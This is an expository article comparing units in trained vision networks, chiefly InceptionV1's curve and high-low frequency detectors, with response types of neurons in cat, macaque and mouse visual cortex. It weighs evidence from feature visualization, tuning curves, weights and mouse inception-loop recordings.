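# Units in artificial vision networks with no known counterpart in biological brains

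## What counts as a neuron type and as a biological counterpart

An artificial vision network is a computer program that learns to recognise what images show, usually by training on many labelled photographs. It contains thousands of small computing elements, called units. Researchers can study the units one at a time, much as physiologists study single nerve cells in an animal, by presenting many images and noting which ones produce a strong response. Some units respond to the same things as nerve cells in the visual system, with edges as the standard example. Others respond to patterns for which nobody had described a matching nerve cell. The significance of such a case depends on what counts as a match and how thoroughly researchers have looked for one.

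The literature on artificial networks often uses "neuron" for both artificial units and nerve cells. Below, "unit" refers to the artificial kind and "neuron" to a nerve cell, except in names and quotations.

### How the networks compute

Much of the work on single units concerns convolutional networks. A convolutional network passes an image, stored as a grid of numbers, through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights, three by three for instance. The network places a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the brightness value beneath it and adds up the products. It then shifts the filter and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image.

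Suppose the left column of a filter holds −1s, the middle column 0s and the right column 1s. Over a patch that is black (0) on the left and white (1) on the right, the sum is 3. Over an evenly grey patch the outer columns cancel and the sum is 0. With white on the left and black on the right the sum is −3, and at this point the network applies rectification: it replaces every negative sum with zero. The result is a detector for vertical edges that go from dark to light, and only those. In symbols, the output of filter *k* at position (*x*, *y*) is

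a_k(x, y) = max(0, b_k + Σ w_k,c(i, j) · a_c(x + i, y + j))

where the sum runs over the positions *i*, *j* inside the filter and over every channel *c* of the layer below, *w* stands for the weights and *b* is a constant. A channel is the map of one filter's outputs across the image. Since the same weights apply at every position, researchers count a whole channel as one unit.

Filters in the second layer run over all the channels of the first, so they can combine edges into a corner or an arc. They also have a larger receptive field, which is the part of the image that can affect a unit at one position. Two stacked layers of three-by-three filters give a receptive field of five by five. Training sets the weights by starting from random values and changing them in small steps that reduce the network's errors in labelling photographs, so any edge detector in the finished network is a by-product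 of that process.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, called a token. In every layer, a step called attention adds to each token a weighted mixture of the others, with weights that depend on the tokens' current contents. A small network then processes each token separately. Attention lets opposite corners of the image influence each other in the first layer, whereas in a convolutional network this takes many layers.

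### From the retina to inferior temporal cortex

Primate vision also proceeds in stages. Signals travel from the retina through a relay, the lateral geniculate nucleus, to the primary visual cortex (V1). The pathway for recognising objects then runs through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT). *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) describes rapid recognition as a largely feedforward cascade along this route, which is the main reason a stack of layers looks like a reasonable model of it. Neurons in V1 respond to short oriented edges. Some V4 neurons respond to the curvature of an object's outline, according to the summary of the physiology in *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*, and IT neurons respond to more complex shapes. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* says that the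 IT population as a whole distinguishes objects while tolerating changes in their position, size, pose and background.

The classic description of single neurons in this system comes from cats. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, recorded from 303 cortical cells while projecting patterns of light onto a screen in front of the anaesthetised animal. They classed 233 of the cells as simple. A simple cell's receptive field has side-by-side regions where light either excites or inhibits the cell, with straight boundaries between them. The cell responds best to a slit or edge aligned with those boundaries, and tilting the stimulus by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually reduced the response greatly or abolished it. They classed the other 70 cells as complex. These also required a particular orientation, but the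 slit or edge could fall almost anywhere in the receptive field.

Simple and complex cells are response types, which are classes of neurons that respond to and ignore the same things. Anatomists classify neurons by the shape of their branches, and geneticists by the genes they express. Units in artificial networks have no branches or genes, so response types are what matter when comparing them with neurons.

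The boundaries between response types are not sharp. Hubel and Wiesel deliberately avoided a rigid classification. They studied 117 of their 233 simple cells mainly with moving stimuli, and thought that some of those might have shown complex properties on closer study. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the images that strongly drive a neuron can differ from one another. Across 10,228 neurons, the values formed a continuous spectrum, with simulated simple cells at one end and simulated complex cells at the other.

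### Where units and neurons agree

Edge detectors are the least controversial match. Most filters in the first layer of a trained convolutional network detect either colour contrast or edges. The edge filters resemble Gabor patches, small sets of light and dark stripes that fade towards the rim, which are also the textbook description of a simple cell's receptive field. The second layer of InceptionV1, a 2014 convolutional network used in many single-unit studies, contains units that add together edge filters of similar orientation, including pairs with light and dark swapped. These units respond to an edge with some tolerance for its exact position and for which side is bright, much as many complex cells do.

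The agreement extends to curve detectors. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each unit responds most strongly to arcs at one orientation, and its response falls gradually as the arc turns. Together the ten cover most orientations. To test this, the team drew artificial curves and varied their orientation and radius separately, a method taken from experiments on curve-detecting neurons. Some of these drawings produced responses 24 standard deviations above a unit's average response to photographs. The units responded to a wide range of radii and were largely unaffected by colour and brightness. One researcher also labelled more than 800 photographs without seeing the unit's responses, and the strongest responses corresponded to the images he had labelled as curves.

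At a coarse level, curve detectors appear to match neurons in animals. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), a companion article, treats them as unsurprising because physiologists had already found curve detectors in the visual cortex. The curve units also respond slightly more when short lines stick out from the curve like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues note a possible parallel in a macaque V4 neuron, for which another team's optimised image was a circular shape with lines protruding outwards. They call this weak evidence, which seems right for one neuron.

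Curve-detecting units and V4 neurons may not match fully. V4 neurons respond to curvature at a particular place on an object's outline, such as its upper right, and it is less clear that units in an early layer do. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve can also shift the units' responses by several standard deviations. *Curve Circuits* (2021) worked out the curve-detecting algorithm from InceptionV1's weights and built a small network by hand that gives similar responses. Nobody can yet do that for a patch of V4, so even this agreed case of a counterpart rests on similar responses, with the circuit unverified.

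### What a counterpart has to share

A biological counterpart should respond most strongly to similar stimuli as the artificial unit does (selectivity), and its response should stay the same under similar changes to a stimulus (invariance). Ideally, it would also have the same role in its circuit, with similar inputs and an output that is used in a similar way.

A neuron's preferred stimulus alone is a poor guide to its type. Hubel and Wiesel described a simple cell and a complex cell that both responded best to a vertical edge. For the simple cell, the edge had to fall on the boundary between the excitatory and inhibitory regions, and a slight shift greatly weakened the response. The complex cell responded to the edge anywhere along a stretch of about 16 degrees of the visual field.

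Researchers often study a unit using a feature visualization, a synthetic image that a computer optimises to drive the unit as strongly as possible. A single image shows the unit's selectivity but almost nothing about its invariance, so several are needed. Ding and colleagues generated twenty different images for each cell, each strong enough to produce at least 85% of the best predicted response. The twenty were nearly identical for simulated simple cells, while for simulated complex cells they showed the same stripes in shifted positions.

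How strictly to require invariance is partly a matter of choice. Ding and colleagues count a change as tolerated if the size of the response survives it, but they note that this may be the wrong test in IT, where neurons often respond less when an object moves or shrinks yet keep the same order of preference among objects. A unit that kept its response size across those changes would count as a counterpart of these neurons if invariance meant keeping that order, but not if it meant keeping response size. A unit also applies the same weights at every image position, which no single neuron does across the visual field, so it should be compared with a population of neurons that have the same response type at different locations.

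The role in the circuit is the hardest part to check. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell collects the outputs of simple cells with the same orientation and staggered positions, but they called the scheme tentative because they could not examine the cells that feed into a given cortical cell. Ding and colleagues came closer to checking it with a data set that combines recordings from mouse cortex with electron-microscope images of the wiring. Among 706 connected pairs of neurons in V1, the receiving neuron tended to be more invariant than the sending one. The increase averaged 0.16 on their index, against 0.14 for pairs whose branches ran close together without connecting. This result fits the proposal, though the difference is small and the pairs involve only 19 sending neurons. No such data exist for most response types, and a claimed counterpart usually means a match in selectivity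 and in whichever invariances researchers have tested.

### Three meanings of "no counterpart"

The phrase "no known counterpart" can mean that a counterpart is impossible because the unit depends on machinery that brains lack. For example, many convolutional networks add a border of zeros around the image so that filters can be applied at its edges, and a unit that detects this border has no obvious equivalent in an animal. Such a claim can be strong, but it requires knowing how the unit works. A brain might produce a similar response in another way, in which case only the unit's mechanism would lack a counterpart.

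"No known counterpart" can also mean that somebody looked and found nothing. The strength of that claim depends on the search. If a response type makes up a fraction *p* of the neurons in an area and a physiologist samples *n* of them at random, the chance of missing it is (1 − p)^n. A random sample of 303 cells, the size of Hubel and Wiesel's, would miss a type that makes up 1% of neurons about 5% of the time, and one that makes up 0.1% about 74% of the time. The search also has to cover the right brain area and the right species. *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice*, by Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues, reports that mouse V1 neurons depart from the Gabor-like pattern familiar from primates, so failing to find a type in one species is weak evidence that another species lacks it.

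Most often, though, "no known counterpart" means only that nobody had reported one when the unit was described. I would not put much weight on that, given how the recordings were made.

 

Hubel and Wiesel recorded only 303 cells from forty cats, most of them for an hour or two, though they estimated that a single column of cortex (a cluster of neighbouring cells that share an orientation) contains thousands. They warned that "new varieties are continually appearing". In lecture slides from 2004, the neuroscientist Bruno Olshausen listed biased sampling first among five problems with the accepted picture of V1, because electrodes more readily pick up neurons with large electrical spikes.

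The second problem on his list, biased stimuli, may be the bigger one. Physiologists traditionally used bars, spots and gratings, which are easy to control but cover very little of what an animal sees. One of Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells responded only weakly to anything they projected, but fired vigorously when they put a black rectangle, such as a piece of tape, against the bright screen. If they had stopped before trying this, they would have recorded the cell as nearly unresponsive.

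Photographs do not fully solve this problem. Ding and colleagues used a network fitted to their recorded mouse neurons to search more than 41 million crops of natural images for ones predicted to produce at least 85% of a neuron's best response. Only 0.006% qualified, and for 63% of the neurons the search found twenty crops or fewer. These are a model's predictions, but they suggest that a session with a few thousand photographs could easily miss what a neuron responds to best. The label "no known counterpart" can also stop applying within a few years. The high-low frequency detector, which responds to fine texture on one side and coarse pattern on the other, seemed surprising in 2021, and in 2026 Ding and colleagues described a close parallel in mouse V1.

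## Inspection of single units: the high-low frequency detectors

The fine and coarse sides of a high-low frequency detector's preferred pattern differ in spatial frequency, which is the number of light-dark cycles in a given distance. Tweed has a high spatial frequency and an out-of-focus wall has a low one.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, presented these units as one of three examples of units that researchers can understand individually, and admitted that they had found them confusing at first. Ludwig Schubert, Chelsea Voss and three colleagues published a detailed study, *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, in January 2021. They found fifteen such units while going through the early layers of InceptionV1, all in the layer mixed3a, about a third of the way through the network. The units mattered to them partly as a test of their method. Researchers who study a network unit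 by unit might understand only the response types they already expect, such as edges and curves, and the team had not expected this one.

The label "high-low frequency detector" could be wrong about what drives a unit in several ways. The unit might instead respond to the outlines of objects, which in photographs often separate a sharp foreground from a blurred background. It might respond to fine texture anywhere in its receptive field, or it might also respond to something unrelated to texture. The team's checks rule out some of these possibilities more firmly than others.

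### Synthetic images and photographs

The first check was feature visualization. The computer starts from an image of random noise and calculates, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the unit's response. It changes each pixel a little in that direction and repeats the process many times. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it raised the response, so Schubert and colleagues treat the result as evidence of what causes the unit to respond. Photographs alone cannot give this evidence, because the feature that drives a unit often appears in them alongside features that do not. For the mixed3a units, the final images had a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other.

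A single optimised image can mislead about what a unit detects. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) describe a unit whose optimised image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. They then optimised several images together and rewarded them for being different. Some of the new images had no eyes, which showed that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur. One photograph that activated it was of a spoon with roughly the same colour and texture as the fur.

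The reward for differing is called a diversity term. In the 2017 version, the computer first summarises each image by a table *G* that records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds at the same places:

G_ij = Σ a_i(x, y) · a_j(x, y)

Here *a_i* is the response of channel *i*, and the sum runs over all positions. The diversity term is the negative of the similarity between these tables, added up over all pairs of images:

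C = −Σ cos(G_m, G_n), for every pair of different images *m* and *n*

The optimisation maximises *C* together with the unit's response. Images with the same mixture of textures have similar tables, so maximising *C* pushes the images towards different textures.

Schubert and colleagues applied a diversity term to unit 136 of mixed3a, and every resulting image kept the contrast between fine and coarse. If the unit had responded about as strongly to something else, such as fine texture on its own, the term should have favoured an image showing it. The team said they were "reasonably confident" on this point. The test is weaker evidence about layout, because *G* adds up over positions, so an image and its mirror image have similar tables and the optimisation gains little by swapping the sides. *Feature Visualization* also notes that a diversity term can introduce unrelated details, and that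 the benefits of different diversity terms were not yet very well understood.

Fine texture in an optimised image could come from the method as well as from the unit, which further complicates the inspection of this response type. Optimisation without constraints tends to fill an image with high-frequency noise, which drives the unit strongly but does not occur in photographs. *Feature Visualization* describes several remedies. Some blur the image at each step or penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, which also removes genuine fine detail. Others shift or rotate the image slightly so that only robust patterns survive. But an artefact of the method would presumably appear on both sides, and the fine texture in these images appeared on only one side.

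For the second check, the team searched ImageNet, the labelled photographs on which InceptionV1 was trained, for the crops that activated a unit most strongly. Many showed a sharp, textured object, such as the lattice of a microphone or the small feathers on a hummingbird's head, in front of a blurred background. Others had no such background. One showed the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen, and another showed the text of a watermark.

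In these photographs, the units often respond at object boundaries, but they also respond where the texture changes and no object ends, which suggests that they don't simply detect boundaries. The photographs are weaker evidence about everything else, because they show only a unit's strongest responses, and because a sharp foreground and a blurred background usually differ in colour, brightness and distance from the camera as well as in frequency.

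### Synthetic tuning curves

To separate these properties, the team drew its own stimuli and used them to plot tuning curves, which show how a unit's response changes with one property of the stimulus while the others stay fixed. As with the curve detectors, the method came from physiology. Olah and colleagues thank the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 about the lack of tuning curves in their work.

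Schubert and colleagues generated images with a fine pattern beside a coarse one and rotated the images through 360 degrees. They did not know how large the difference in frequency had to be, so they varied the ratio between the two frequencies as well, producing a grid of stimuli for each unit. Varying the ratio also showed whether a unit's preference for one orientation persisted when the frequencies changed.

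Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and the units' ranges together covered all 360 degrees. Rotating a high-low stimulus by 180 degrees swaps its fine and coarse sides, unlike a plain bar, which looks the same after the rotation. A unit that treated the two arrangements alike would have shown two peaks 180 degrees apart, so the curves test whether a unit is sensitive to layout, which the diversity term could not do.

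They also show that the units can respond without objects or photographic blur, because the stimuli contain neither. The grid has only two axes, so it doesn't test how a unit's response depends on colour or on the contrast of the texture. Colour probably has some effect, because the fine side of the optimised images contained only greens and magentas, which the team tentatively traced to units in the layer below that respond slightly to those colours.

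### How the network builds the response

A tuning curve describes what a unit does. The weights show how the unit does it.

The network could have produced a unit with a preferred direction in at least two ways. The layer below might already contain units that respond to a change of texture in a particular direction, and the mixed3a unit might combine several of these. Alternatively, the layer below might contain units that respond to fine or coarse texture regardless of direction, and the mixed3a unit might take input from fine-texture units on one side of its receptive field and coarse-texture units on the other.

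The weights supported the second arrangement. For unit 110 of mixed3a, most of the strong weights from the layer below, conv2d2, fell into two groups. Units in one group excited unit 110 from the left of its receptive field and inhibited it from the right, and units in the other group did the opposite. The team found the same two groups connected to the other high-low detectors in different spatial patterns.

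To check that the groups were real, the team used non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that approximates a large table of numbers by a few simpler parts. Let *W_c,u(p)* be the weight from lower channel *c*, at position *p*, to detector *u*. With two parts, the approximation is

W_c,u(p) ≈ h_c · s_u(p) + l_c · t_u(p)

The numbers *h_c* and *l_c* measure how much each lower channel belongs to the first and second part, and the method requires them to be nonnegative. The spatial patterns *s_u(p)* and *t_u(p)* can take positive and negative values, so a part can excite a detector from one side and inhibit it from the other.

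The first part collects units that respond to fine texture, and the second collects units that respond to coarse texture. Neither part depends on a single lower unit. The five largest memberships range from 0.93 to 0.55 in the fine part and from 0.44 to 0.34 in the coarse part. The team found a similar split when they traced the connections one layer further back.

The labels "fine" and "coarse" first came from feature visualizations of the two parts, which might have shown only particular fine or coarse patterns, so the team also tested the parts with single-frequency stimuli at various rotations. The responses changed with frequency but little with rotation, as the second arrangement requires. The two parts had nearly opposite spatial patterns, with one exciting a detector where the other inhibits it. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues,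 2020) shows that the same pattern of weights rotates from one detector to the next, which explains why the family covers the full circle of orientations.

A toy calculation shows what this wiring does. Suppose a detector prefers fine texture on the left. Let *H* be the high-frequency energy on one side of its receptive field, meaning the strength of the fine texture there, and *L* the low-frequency energy. The detector adds the energies in its preferred arrangement, subtracts those in the reverse arrangement and rectifies the result:

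r = max(0, H_left + L_right − L_left − H_right)

Suppose, for illustration, that a finely textured area has *H* = 0.9 and *L* = 0.1, and a coarse area has the reverse.

| Image | Sum before rectification | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Fine on the left, coarse on the right | 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Fine on both sides | 0.9 + 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| Coarse on both sides | 0.1 + 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 0 | 0 |
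| Coarse on the left, fine on the right | 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −1.6 | 0 |

The subtraction makes the unit a detector of change. If the unit only added *H_left* and *L_right*, uniform fine texture would give 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, well over half of the response to the preferred image. The toy unit would also respond to fine texture next to a blank area, where both energies are zero, but its response would be only 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

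The real circuit is more complicated. Unit 181 in conv2d2 already responds to a contrast between textures, so it could have supplied a ready-made direction, but its weights to detector 70 suggest that it acts mainly as another source of high-frequency evidence. The factorisation is also simplified. InceptionV1 compresses the output of conv2d2 in a small intermediate step before mixed3a, and the team multiplied the weights across this step as if it contained no rectification. They thought the compression might partly explain why the two parts came out so cleanly in this network, but they found similar parts in networks without it, which makes this less of a concern.

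### How later layers use the detectors

In the next layer, mixed3b, the team ranked units by the overall size of their weights from the high-low detectors. Eight of the top twenty help detect some kind of boundary. The others include units for bumps, curve-like shapes and textures.

Boundary unit 345 responds to vertical boundaries between objects. It receives input from edge detectors, colour-contrast units, units that respond to the ends of lines, and high-low detectors. High-low detectors for a vertical transition excite it strongly, whichever side has the finer texture. In the toy model, adding the detector's output to that of its mirror image produces this behaviour. The sum is 1.6 for either arrangement and still 0 for uniform texture. An object can be sharper or blurrier than its surroundings, so the direction of the change does little to help a unit detect a boundary.

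High-low detectors also inhibit some later units. These units have negative weights from the detectors at places where an object should be continuous, so a change of texture there reduces their response.

This pattern of use supports the team's account, though only indirectly. If the fifteen units had mainly responded to fine texture, their strongest connections would probably lead to texture units and treat the two sides differently. The weights show that boundary units receive input from high-low detectors, but the study does not report removing the detectors to see how much worse the boundary units become. The loss might be small, since the boundary units can also use edges and colour contrast.

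### The same response in other networks

A response type found in one trained network might be an accident of that network's design or its random starting weights. Olah and colleagues had already reported in *Zoom In* that high-low frequency detectors appeared in several networks, including AlexNet and VGG19, but called their evidence on recurrence "anecdotal".

The 2021 study shows individual units resembling those in InceptionV1 in three other networks trained to label photographs: AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. The detectors are at about 29% of the depth of AlexNet and ResNetV2-50, and about 33% of the depth of InceptionV1 and InceptionV4, where depth is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. In each network, the units' preferred orientations cover the full circle. The team also factorised the weights in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3, and again obtained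 a fine part and a coarse part with nearly opposite spatial patterns.

They also examined a version of AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, and found what they call candidates for the down-up, left-right and up-down directions. This is weaker evidence, but it makes it less likely that the response depends on ImageNet's labels.

All of these are convolutional networks trained on photographs, and photographs taken with a lens contain a lot of blur. Schubert and colleagues accept that one could imagine artificial training images that would not produce the detectors. Their results suggest that a convolutional network trained on ordinary photographs will usually develop such units, but do not establish whether other kinds of networks, or networks trained on other images, would do so.

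### Objections to feature visualization

Feature visualization has attracted serious criticism, some of it based on experiments with InceptionV1 itself. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether the synthetic images help people predict a unit's responses. Participants saw images that drove a unit very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would drive it strongly. Ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second experiment with 23 participants, accuracy with the best form of presentation was 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs.

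The synthetic images were informative, but ordinary photographs were more so. Participants did not do significantly better on units that researchers had selected as easy to interpret than on units chosen at random, so selection does not explain the result. The comparison may favor photographs somewhat, because participants were predicting responses to photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that these are the responses one usually wants to explain. They also chose the new photographs from the two extremes of each unit's range to make the task as easy as possible, so even 92% accuracy is little evidence of how well people would predict moderate responses.

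Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, raise a more fundamental objection. They built networks in which feature visualizations have nothing to do with how the units respond to photographs. In one design, a unit *F* responds to feathers and a unit *D* to doughnuts. A small added classifier outputs *E* = 1 for a photograph and *E* = 0 for an image from the optimisation process. The new unit *A* computes

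A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F + kE − k)

where *k* is a number larger than any response of *D* or *F*. For a photograph, the first term is zero and the second equals *F*, so *A* responds to feathers. During optimisation, the second term is zero and the first equals *D*, so the optimised image shows a doughnut. The team did this to every unit in InceptionV1's last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network they used a different trick to give all 512 units in a layer almost the same visualization, with no loss of accuracy.

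Schubert and colleagues studied a network that nobody had tampered with, so the question for their work is whether something similar happens in ordinary networks. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on an unmodified InceptionV1. They took feature visualizations for last-layer units, each of which corresponds to one label, and compared the activity they caused in every earlier layer with the activity caused by photographs of the same class. Through the first two-thirds of the network, a visualization and a photograph of the same class caused activity about as different as two photographs of unrelated classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

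The layer mixed3a lies within those first two-thirds, but the result does not transfer directly to the high-low frequency detectors, because the visualizations in this test were optimised for units in the last layer. Geirhos and colleagues chose that layer because the correct answer is known there, since the "cat" unit should respond to cats. For a hidden unit, the correct answer is not known in advance. An image optimised for a mixed3a unit also passes through far fewer layers before it reaches that unit, which may make such a divergence less likely, though their test does not establish this.

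They also proved a limit on how well a unit's extreme responses can predict its other responses. Suppose someone knows which images produce a unit's largest and smallest responses, and how large these are. Always guessing the value halfway between them is never wrong by more than half the unit's range. The theorem states that, for neural networks in general, no rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for any rule there is a possible unit with the same two extreme images for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image. This is a worst-case result and does not show that training often produces such units, but it means that a feature visualization cannot establish what a unit does without other information about the unit.

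### What the other checks add

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations for exploration rather than confirmation, and always combining them with other methods. By that standard, the visualizations of the high-low frequency detectors are a good way to form the hypothesis, but the evidence for it has to come from the remaining checks.

The photographs are fairly good evidence of what a unit detects. They pass the similarity test by definition, since the network processes them as photographs, and in Borowski and colleagues' experiments they were a better guide than synthetic images. The mathematical objection still applies, because two units can respond most strongly to the same ten photographs and differ on every other image.

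That objection applies much less to the tuning curves, because they include the stimuli to which a unit responds weakly. The curves could also have contradicted the hypothesis, for example by showing no preferred direction. Their weakness is that the stimuli are artificial too. A version of Geirhos and colleagues' test could show whether these stimuli produce activity in the early layers like that produced by photographs with a similar change in texture, but the 2021 study contains no such comparison.

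I think the weights are the strongest evidence, because the theorem concerns people who know only a unit's extremes, and the weights provide the missing information. Anyone who traced the inputs of the doctored unit *A* would find the classifier and the doughnut pathway. Schubert and colleagues traced the inputs of their detectors and found two sets of texture units on opposite sides, whose frequency preferences they then confirmed with tuning curves. This accounts for the large weights, but many small weights could still add up to a secondary preference.

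The findings on later layers and on other networks depend more on visualizations. The label "boundary detector" comes from the same kind of inspection as "high-low frequency detector", but with less published testing. For the other networks, the published evidence consists of visualizations and factorised weights, without tuning curves. The matching weights make a coincidence unlikely, but I trust the description of the InceptionV1 units more than the claim that the units elsewhere behave the same way.

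Olah and colleagues listed seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors and said that all seven could be adapted to high-low detectors. The 2021 study also leaves out two of these tests for the high-low detectors in InceptionV1. One is to rotate photographs that activate one unit and check that its neighbours in the family take over. The other is to set the weights by hand and see whether the artificial copy responds like the original. High-low detectors therefore remain less thoroughly tested than curve detectors.

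### What the researchers claimed about brains

None of these checks involved an animal. Schubert and colleagues wrote that they would not have expected to find high-low frequency detectors, and contrasted them with curve detectors, which were already known in animals. They did not say that brains lack high-low frequency detectors or report searching the physiological literature for them. The physiology papers they cite cover other topics, such as how macaque V4 neurons respond to curvature.

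A summary of *High-Low Frequency Detectors* on the ML Anthology website calls the units "a previously undocumented family of feature detectors". This wording is the website's own and refers only to units in InceptionV1, and *Zoom In* had presented these units ten months earlier.

If anything, Olah and colleagues leaned towards expecting a biological counterpart. *Zoom In* raises the possibility that artificial networks might predict response types that physiologists would later find in animals. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors to the researchers as a possible candidate. The researchers thought a successful prediction would be extremely strong evidence for their hypothesis that different visual systems learn similar features.

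The 2021 study ends by speculating that high-low frequency detectors may not be so unnatural, since they had appeared in so many networks. It notes that blur can serve as a cue to depth in virtual reality, and suggests that frequency detection "might well be commonplace in both natural and artificial vision systems". This is less specific than a prediction that some neurons compare fine texture on one side with coarse pattern on the other, and the study names no species or brain area in which to look. In 2021, the detector had no known counterpart only in the sense that nobody had reported looking for one. Five years later, recordings of neurons in mouse V1 showed a parallel.

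## Recordings from animals: the search for counterparts

Ding and colleagues asked which changes to an image leave a neuron's response in mouse V1 unchanged. They were not testing a prediction from artificial networks, and they brought in the high-low frequency detectors only when discussing their results. They came across a candidate counterpart because their method, the inception loop, assumes little about what a neuron should respond to.

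### How an inception loop works

An inception loop temporarily replaces the animal with a network that imitates its neurons. A mouse can look at a few thousand images in a session, but a computer can try millions on the network. The experimenter then shows the most informative images to the mouse.

On the first day, the team showed an awake mouse 5,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet for half a second each. The mouse's neurons contained a protein that glows when they are active, and the team used a microscope to record thousands of them at once in the upper layers of V1. A neuron's response to the same picture varies between showings, so the team showed 100 of the photographs ten times each.

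Overnight, researchers trained a convolutional network to reproduce the recorded responses. The network predicts every recorded neuron's response from the same three convolutional layers, using separate readout weights for each neuron. Other parts of the network correct for eye movements, running and pupil size. Neuroscientists call such a network a digital twin.

To test the twin, the team used the 100 repeated photographs, which they had kept out of the training. They took the correlation between the predicted and the average recorded responses, CC_abs, and divided it by the highest correlation that the neuron's own variability would allow, CC_max:

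CC_norm = CC_abs / CC_max

The median was 0.71 across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice. Squaring this gives about 0.5, so the twin accounts for roughly half of the repeatable variation in a typical neuron's responses to photographs. Other good models of mouse V1 do about as well, but the twin could still easily be wrong about an unusual image.

For each neuron, the computer then looked for the image with the highest predicted response, using the same kind of pixel-by-pixel optimisation that produces a feature visualization. It made twenty noisy copies of this best image and changed them all together to minimise

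L = (1/20) Σ max(0.85 − r_i / r_best, 0) − λ · min d(I_i, I_j)

Here *r_i* is the predicted response to image *I_i*, *r_best* is the predicted response to the best image, *d* is the distance between two images in pixel values, and *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. The first term penalises any image whose predicted response falls below 85% of the best. The second rewards distance between the two most similar images in the set. If it rewarded the average distance instead, the twenty images could have formed a few tight clusters. If the twin's predictions are right, the neuron should tolerate whatever differs among the finished images.

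On the second day, the team showed these images to the same mouse and recorded from the same neurons. They matched neurons across days by position, responses to the repeated photographs and appearance under the microscope. About 56% of the target neurons in a session passed all three checks. In 500 neurons from eight mice, the twenty images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image. The twin therefore somewhat overestimated the responses, but the neurons produced most of the predicted response.

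The team tested whether the twenty images worked only because they resembled the best image, using control images that were closer to it, pixel for pixel, than any of the twenty. Controls that differed from the best image in random directions produced only 55% of the response to the twenty images, and similar patches of photographs produced 63%. The team also tested whether the mouse could see the differences between such images. Using the activity of the whole recorded population, a simple classifier identified which of two images the mouse was viewing with a median accuracy of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

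### A receptive field in two parts

For some neurons, the twenty images looked like patches cut from different places in one patterned cloth. Ding and colleagues call these texture cells, by analogy with units that other researchers found in the hidden layers of object-recognition networks.

Many other neurons tolerated such shifts in only part of the receptive field, where the response stayed strong as the texture moved. In the rest, the twenty images all showed nearly the same pattern in the same place. The team named this property bipartite invariance and called the two parts the variable subfield and the fixed subfield.

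To test the description, they built images according to it. Let *T* be a large texture that the computer has optimised for a neuron, and let *B* be the neuron's best image. The masks *m_V* and *m_F* cut out the variable and fixed subfields. Each new image is

I = m_V · T + m_F · B

with *T* shifted to a different random position each time. For comparison, the team also made images in which an optimised texture filled the whole receptive field. They showed both kinds to the mice. The two-part images produced 86% of the response to the original twenty images, and the whole-field textures produced only 31%.

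The comparison slightly favors the two-part images over the whole-field textures, because every two-part image contains a piece of the neuron's best image. If the fixed subfield covered most of the receptive field, we would expect a strong response. The team therefore repeated the analysis without the neurons whose two-part images consisted mostly of the fixed pattern, and the remaining neurons still responded strongly.

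They also removed or exchanged one subfield at a time, again in the living animal. Blanking out the fixed subfield of the best image reduced the response to 74%, and blanking out the variable subfield reduced it to 33%. Filling the fixed subfield of the two-part images with random pieces of photographs reduced the response to 55%, and replacing the texture with one optimised for another neuron reduced it to 74%. Both subfields and their contents therefore affected the response, but the neurons depended much more on having some texture in the variable subfield than on having the fixed pattern beside it.

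Bipartite neurons are not a sharply separate class. The team computed an index of how much of the receptive field can hold a shifting texture before the predicted response drops. The median was 0.53 for simulated simple cells, 0.65 for mouse neurons and 0.87 for simulated complex cells. For most of the experiments in live mice, the team picked neurons with varied images. They report that the findings also held for neurons picked at random from those with reliable, well-predicted responses.

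### Fine texture and boundaries

So far, nothing in this account requires one subfield to contain finer detail than the other. The evidence for that comes from the twins.

Because spatial frequency is hard to measure in a small, irregular patch of an image, the team compared the two-part images with versions in which the texture also filled the fixed subfield. In 76.5% of the neurons, the texture had the higher median frequency. Simulated simple and complex cells showed hardly any difference between the subfields.

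They then placed thousands of pieces of bird photographs in one subfield at a time while leaving the other unchanged. In 79.1% of neurons, the predicted response tended to be weaker when the fixed subfield had finer content, and in 64.8% it tended to be stronger when the variable subfield did. The direction is fairly consistent, but the effects are small. The median correlations were −0.14 and 0.09, so the fineness of the content in either subfield explains about 2% or less of the variation in a typical neuron's predicted response.

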